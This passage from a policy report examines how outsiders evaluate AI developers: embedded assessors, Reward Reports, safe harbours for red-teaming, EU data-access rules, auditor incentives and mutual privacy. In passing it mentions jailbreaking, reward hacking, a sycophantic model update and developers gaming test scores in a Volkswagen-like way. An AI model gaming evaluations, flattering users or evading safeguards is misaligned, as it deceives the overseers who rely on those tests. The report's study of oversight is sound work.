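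Other critics object to the narrow scope of OpenAI's programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Without them, an assessor may never learn that engineers were worried about something outside the agreed scope. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

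OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Both points are reasonable. If METR discovers a serious failure in the largest RL run, the finding will be valid and important even though METR saw no other run. A favourable report would be harder to interpret, because it would cover only the systems that OpenAI had agreed to let METR examine.

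On-site assessments also create problems for companies. Charnock and colleagues note that visitors may come across trade secrets unrelated to their task, that findings can cause legal trouble, and that staff have to spend time helping. Inspectors in banking, nuclear power and food production work on site despite similar difficulties. Developers can reduce the risks by vetting evaluators, limiting what they take out of the building and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor.

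Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes a more basic objection. Anthropic has compared its evaluators with the government examiners who work inside banks, and Gyges replies that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses the social ties. Its November report is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it, since the report publicised the extent of Anthropic's redactions and a misleading emphasis in an earlier company statement. But the objection about authority stands, because METR works at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank cannot ask its examiner to leave. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their access and independence.

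### Staff who speak to evaluators

Evaluators also depend on employees to tell them where to look. Von Arx told NPR that staff "help you find your blind spots". A dispute at OpenAI has made it less clear what its staff can safely tell outsiders.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, but said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking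 out".

These accounts do not establish whether the researchers broke a legitimate rule. A company has good reason to punish employees who leak its secrets, and an evaluator's access does not entitle every employee to share everything. But whichever account is right, the case could make staff more cautious, because employees who do not know what they are allowed to share have an incentive to say nothing. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

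An OpenAI policy prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns and recognises their right to report to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. METR is a private non-profit, so that right does not clearly cover conversations with its staff.

The November agreements set clearer rules but give OpenAI considerable control over these conversations. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. The team can ask to speak to more people. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

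Requiring confirmation helps keep rumours and misunderstandings out of a report, but it is harder to justify making assessors involve the company, because this prevents the candid one-to-one conversations that the Forum asks for. An employee who suspects that a manager is hiding a fault would have to let the company know before explaining it to Apollo. OpenAI could let staff speak to assessors in confidence and still control publication, since assessors already have to submit their reports for redaction.

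## Access, legal risk and who pays

Assessors who work inside a company can ask its engineers what they trained a model to do. Other outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes, on tests that its terms of service may forbid, or on laws that make it share data.

To explain how an RL system behaves, an outsider needs to know its reward, its observations, its update schedule and how the company monitors it. A policy can react only to the observations it receives. A feed that receives the time of day could learn that tired users are easier to keep online at 2 a.m., which would be much harder without that input. The update schedule shows how soon a test result may go out of date. The monitoring shows which harms the company is likely to notice. For example, a company that tracks only watch time will not detect that users are losing sleep.

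### Reward Reports

The Berkeley white paper on RL and public policy proposed that developers record this information in Reward Reports. Gilbert and colleagues wanted regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups to use the reports, so that outsiders could audit a company's design choices and challenge them in court.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) provides a template for documenting these systems. It covers the system's goal, the measures in its reward, known cases of reward hacking, the people it affects and how they can contest its decisions. It also covers the data used for retraining, the test results and the events that should trigger a new version of the report. A Reward Report is meant to change with the system, unlike earlier formats such as model cards, which describe a model at one point in time. A changelog records each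 update and the reason for it.

One of the examples is an imagined deployment in which an RL policy advises connected cars on a California freeway, to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. Its reward at each moment is

r = 25 − |25 − v| − 0.1 × Σᵢ max(1 − hᵢ, 0),

where v is the speed of the traffic in metres per second, 25 is the target speed and hᵢ is the gap in seconds between car i and the vehicle ahead. Below the target, each metre per second of lost speed costs one point, while a car that follows half a second too closely costs only 0.05. The policy would therefore break even if it gained one metre per second by letting 20 cars follow that closely. A collision ends the simulation and forfeits all later reward, which discourages the worst tailgating. Even so, an outsider who had read the formula would know to test following distances.

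The most detailed real example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve with user feedback. Gilbert and colleagues prepared its report with help from Meta's team. The report lists users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a performance measure, but notes that they may reflect only unusually good or bad replies, since users reacted positively to only about 4% of the largest version's messages. Downvoting was users' only direct way to contest a message.

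The report lacks much of the information an evaluator would want. Meta had not published how often it would retrain the chatbot, and the report leaves open how Meta would weigh users' feedback against the paid labels used in the original training. The fields for how the reward is measured and for engineering tricks are blank. Outsiders can use such a report to show what a company has not disclosed, but only the company can supply the missing facts.

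There is little sign that companies have adopted Reward Reports. The project's website offers a template but lists no company or regulator that uses it. Hugging Face teaches the format in *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, a course unit by Nathan Lambert, who helped invent it. In medicine, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) proposes a similar "evidence card" that lists every part of the reward and who helped to choose it, and shows how the results change when the weights or the time horizon change.

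Publishing the full report could also let spammers use a platform's exact reward to game its feed. A company could avoid this by giving the full report to auditors or regulators and publishing a shorter version.

### Testing without permission

Researchers who cannot get a company's documents can still test its product, but doing so may break the company's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of popular AI systems prohibited many common methods of safety research, such as jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). A company could respond by closing the researcher's account, ending any other work that depended on it.

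Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator produced plagiarised images. The company gave no warning or reason. Because companies do not refund suspended accounts, such research can cost hundreds of dollars.

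Researchers also risk being sued. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unclear how far either law covers attacks on AI models. But when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking.

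Longpre and colleagues propose two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow set rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts. Longpre and colleagues reviewed seven companies' policies in early 2024 and found no full legal safe harbour.

| Company | Legal safe harbour | Discloses how it enforces its rules | Gives reasons for enforcement | Allows appeals |
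|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Partial | Yes | No | Partly |
| Anthropic | Partial | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Partial | No | No | No |
| Cohere | Partial | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Partly |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Partly |

Most of the partial protections covered only traditional security research, such as finding a way into other people's accounts. OpenAI extended its protections to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. Meta and Anthropic kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which left researchers with little protection.

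Attackers could pose as researchers, but Longpre and colleagues argue that the legal safe harbour would depend on what someone had done, so anyone who misused a model or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it. The technical safe harbour is harder to design, because a company has to decide whether to block an account before it knows the user's purpose. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits vet researchers and give them traceable access, or that an independent body review appeals. Neither safe harbour would protect researchers from criminal liability, which a company cannot waive.

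Nobody knows how much research these risks have prevented. Longpre and colleagues rely on informal discussions with their peers, which they acknowledge leave out people who were deterred completely. They also report that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, but a researcher who cannot predict how a company will respond has a reason to choose a less sensitive topic.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). A follow-up, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), specifies that a company should not take legal action against a researcher unless it has evidence that the researcher broke its rules of engagement.

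In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, launched a standard promise of legal protection for good-faith AI research that its customers can adopt. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) explains that adopters agree not to sue researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from terms of service and to support them if someone else makes a claim against them. The promise covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls. A company that builds an app on another developer's model could therefore authorise tests of its app but not of the underlying model.

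### Data that European platforms must share

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers who meet certain conditions, including those at non-profit organisations, can obtain data that is public on the platform, such as posts and view counts.

Access to non-public data has stricter conditions. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or to minors, or the platform's efforts to reduce them. The regulator in the country where the platform is based decides whether to approve the researchers and request the data. The platform then has 15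 days to object that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose an alternative.

Article 40 also lets regulators require a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender system. This is the closest European law comes to a compulsory Reward Report, although the explanation goes to the regulator, not the public.

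The route to non-public data opened only on 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. The rules set up a common application process and give examples of data that researchers might request. These include the data used to personalise recommendations and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform randomly gives users different versions of a feature. The test results could be especially valuable because platforms run these tests on far more users than outside researchers can afford to recruit.

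Article 40 does not let researchers order a new experiment, so they can study only the changes a company chose to test and the outcomes it chose to record. A platform that tests new rankings for their effect on watch time may have no data on sleep or political hostility. Researchers would also need a dated list of other changes to the feed, which the academics who worked with Meta in 2020 never had.

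The Commission has started to enforce the right to public data. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers. X's terms of service had banned eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping (using software to copy pages). The decision affects legal risk as well as access, because it means a large platform cannot use its terms of service to cancel a right the Act gives researchers.

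### Requirements for outside evaluation

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a safety chapter for developers of the most capable AI models. Developers who sign it agree to appoint independent external evaluators in addition to testing their models themselves. They can skip the external evaluation if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The code also includes a form of safe harbour, in which developers promise not to retaliate against external evaluators who test and publish within set rules.

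The code is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers for breaching the underlying duties.

The exception for similar models could weaken the requirement for systems trained with RL. A developer might treat a retrained model as similar to its predecessor because the two have the same architecture and similar test scores, even though a new reward has changed how the model behaves.

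Illinois Senate Bill 315 provides for an annual audit. Whether a yearly check is frequent enough depends on what the auditor examines. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it. An auditor who tested the live model on one random day that year would have had only about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. But an auditor who examined OpenAI's release process at any time before the update could have noticed that the process included no specific test for sycophancy.

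### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

Compulsory audits can still be dishonest. The best evidence on how to make them honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law requires some industrial plants to have annual pollution audits. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

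The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants, and randomly selected 233 of the plants for a new audit system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while independent measurements found that 59% did. The auditors had therefore passed at least 52 of every 59 offending plants, or 88%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly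 under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The repeat measurements may have been important, because repeating even a small share of readings makes regular cheating risky. If technicians repeat a random fifth of the readings, an auditor who falsifies one has an 80% chance of avoiding detection, but an auditor who falsifies ten has only an 11% chance of avoiding detection on all ten.

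The finding about incentives probably applies to AI, because an auditor who hopes to be hired again has the same reason to please a technology company as a factory. The remedy is harder to copy, for several reasons:

- Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it. Few such limits exist for deception or reward hacking, so two honest auditors could disagree.
- Gujarat had many plants and many auditors. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and few organisations can assess them, so random assignment would leave little to chance.
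- A technician can return to a chimney. Repeating an AI test requires the same version of the model, which the developer may already have replaced.
- The regulator could punish plants that broke the limit. An auditor's accurate report on an AI model may have no consequences if nobody has the power to act on it.

Some of the design would transfer more easily. A regulator or an industry fund could pay assessors a fixed fee, and a second team could repeat a random sample of their tests on a stored copy of the model. Ending payment by the developer would not by itself make assessors independent. METR, for example, takes no payment from Anthropic but still depends on the company for access.

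### A proposal for auditing AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a full auditing system for companies with the most capable models. Auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally and how its managers make safety decisions.

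The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, requires more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

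Auditors would state the conditions under which each audit's findings hold, and the findings would lapse when those conditions changed. This fits RL systems well. For example, an auditor could specify that a finding about reward hacking holds only until the developer begins another round of RL. Automated checks would monitor for changes between full audits.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a company they might audit. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. A non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for research into ways of paying auditors that reduce their dependence on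 the companies they audit, which is the problem the Gujarat experiment addressed.

They also want to give companies reasons to accept audits before any law requires them. Governments could require their AI suppliers to undergo audits and carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer that might have to pay for an accident has a financial interest in an accurate audit, though it would still need someone able to do one.

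The proposal's contributors include staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and an AI insurance company, all of which could gain work from more auditing. That is no reason to reject the proposal, but nobody has tested the complete system, and the case for it rests largely on comparisons with other industries. The system also needs many more auditors quickly, without a loss of care, and Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could turn into a box-ticking exercise.

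### What developers and evaluators need to keep secret

Developers have good reasons for limiting access. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, explain that a leak of a model's weights could cost its developer an investment of tens of millions of dollars and help people misuse the model. Training data may contain private information about users, which privacy law protects. Training methods are trade secrets that could save a competitor a lot of computing, and attackers could use details of the safeguards to get around them. Less respectably, Bucknall and colleagues add, secrecy about training data can help a company avoid liability for breaching copyright.

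The reasons for restricting access justify different limits. Evaluators do not need their own copy of the weights, and they can often use samples of user data with the names removed. But they do need to know exactly which model version they tested, since a company could otherwise release a different one. An arbitrary version number would identify the tested version without revealing secrets.

Companies usually protect the rest by contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its agreements with organisations that test models before release. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements. Before they publish, OpenAI reviews their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy and must approve it in writing. The outputs of any model still unreleased when the tester wants to publish are confidential. A tester who found dangerous behaviour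 in a model that OpenAI then used only internally would therefore need the company's permission to reveal it. The embedded assessments that began in late 2026 give assessors more control over their reports.

OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results. Testers therefore get no direct reward for a favourable finding, but they still have an incentive to please the company so that it hires them again. The same incentive corrupted the audits of plants in Gujarat.

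Evaluators also have information to protect, because test questions that a developer sees may end up in the training data. The next model will then score well without being more capable or safer. RL makes this worse because a task that a program can score can also be used as a training task without changes. Even a developer that knows only the scoring method can raise a model's score without improving the behaviour the score is supposed to measure.

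Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars used steering position, speed and other clues to detect official emissions tests, and fully ran their pollution controls only during those tests. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and runs the model on its own computers.

Bucknall and colleagues call the combined difficulty the mutual privacy problem. Let P be the information that each side wants to keep private and R the information that it needs from the other, with D for the developer and E for the evaluator. The problem exists when

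P_D ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_D ≠ ∅,

meaning that each side needs something the other wants to hide.

| | Needs from the other side | Wants to keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Proof that the evaluator stays within agreed limits and protects confidential information | Weights, training methods, training data, details of safeguards |
| Evaluator | The exact model version, a copy without safeguards, information about training, the model's internal activity | Test questions, methods, scoring |

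Most outside tests run through the developer's own interface, which lets the developer record every question and answer. If it monitors evaluators for rule-breaking, it can see the test questions even if it has no interest in them. OpenAI says it offers testers "zero-data retention" where needed, so that it keeps no record. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an evaluator may have no way to verify such a promise.

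A neutral third party could run the test and tell each side only what it needs to know, but both sides would have to trust it. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer chip that processes data without letting the computer's owner read it. In an early demonstration, evaluators ran a private test this way without seeing the model's weights, though they learned its architecture. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no cryptographic method that could prove a developer was not recording an evaluator's questions.

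Keeping test methods secret from the developer can also make a test worse. After METR, then called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but they would rather companies gave evaluators more information than saw the tests in advance. Evaluators might then spend time rediscovering things the company already knew, but that may be worth it to keep the tests independent.

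For now, developers can usually set the terms, because most evaluations are voluntary and a company can refuse if it dislikes an evaluator's conditions. A legal requirement to take part would strengthen the evaluators' position, but a badly drafted one could force developers to give access that puts their models' weights at risk.
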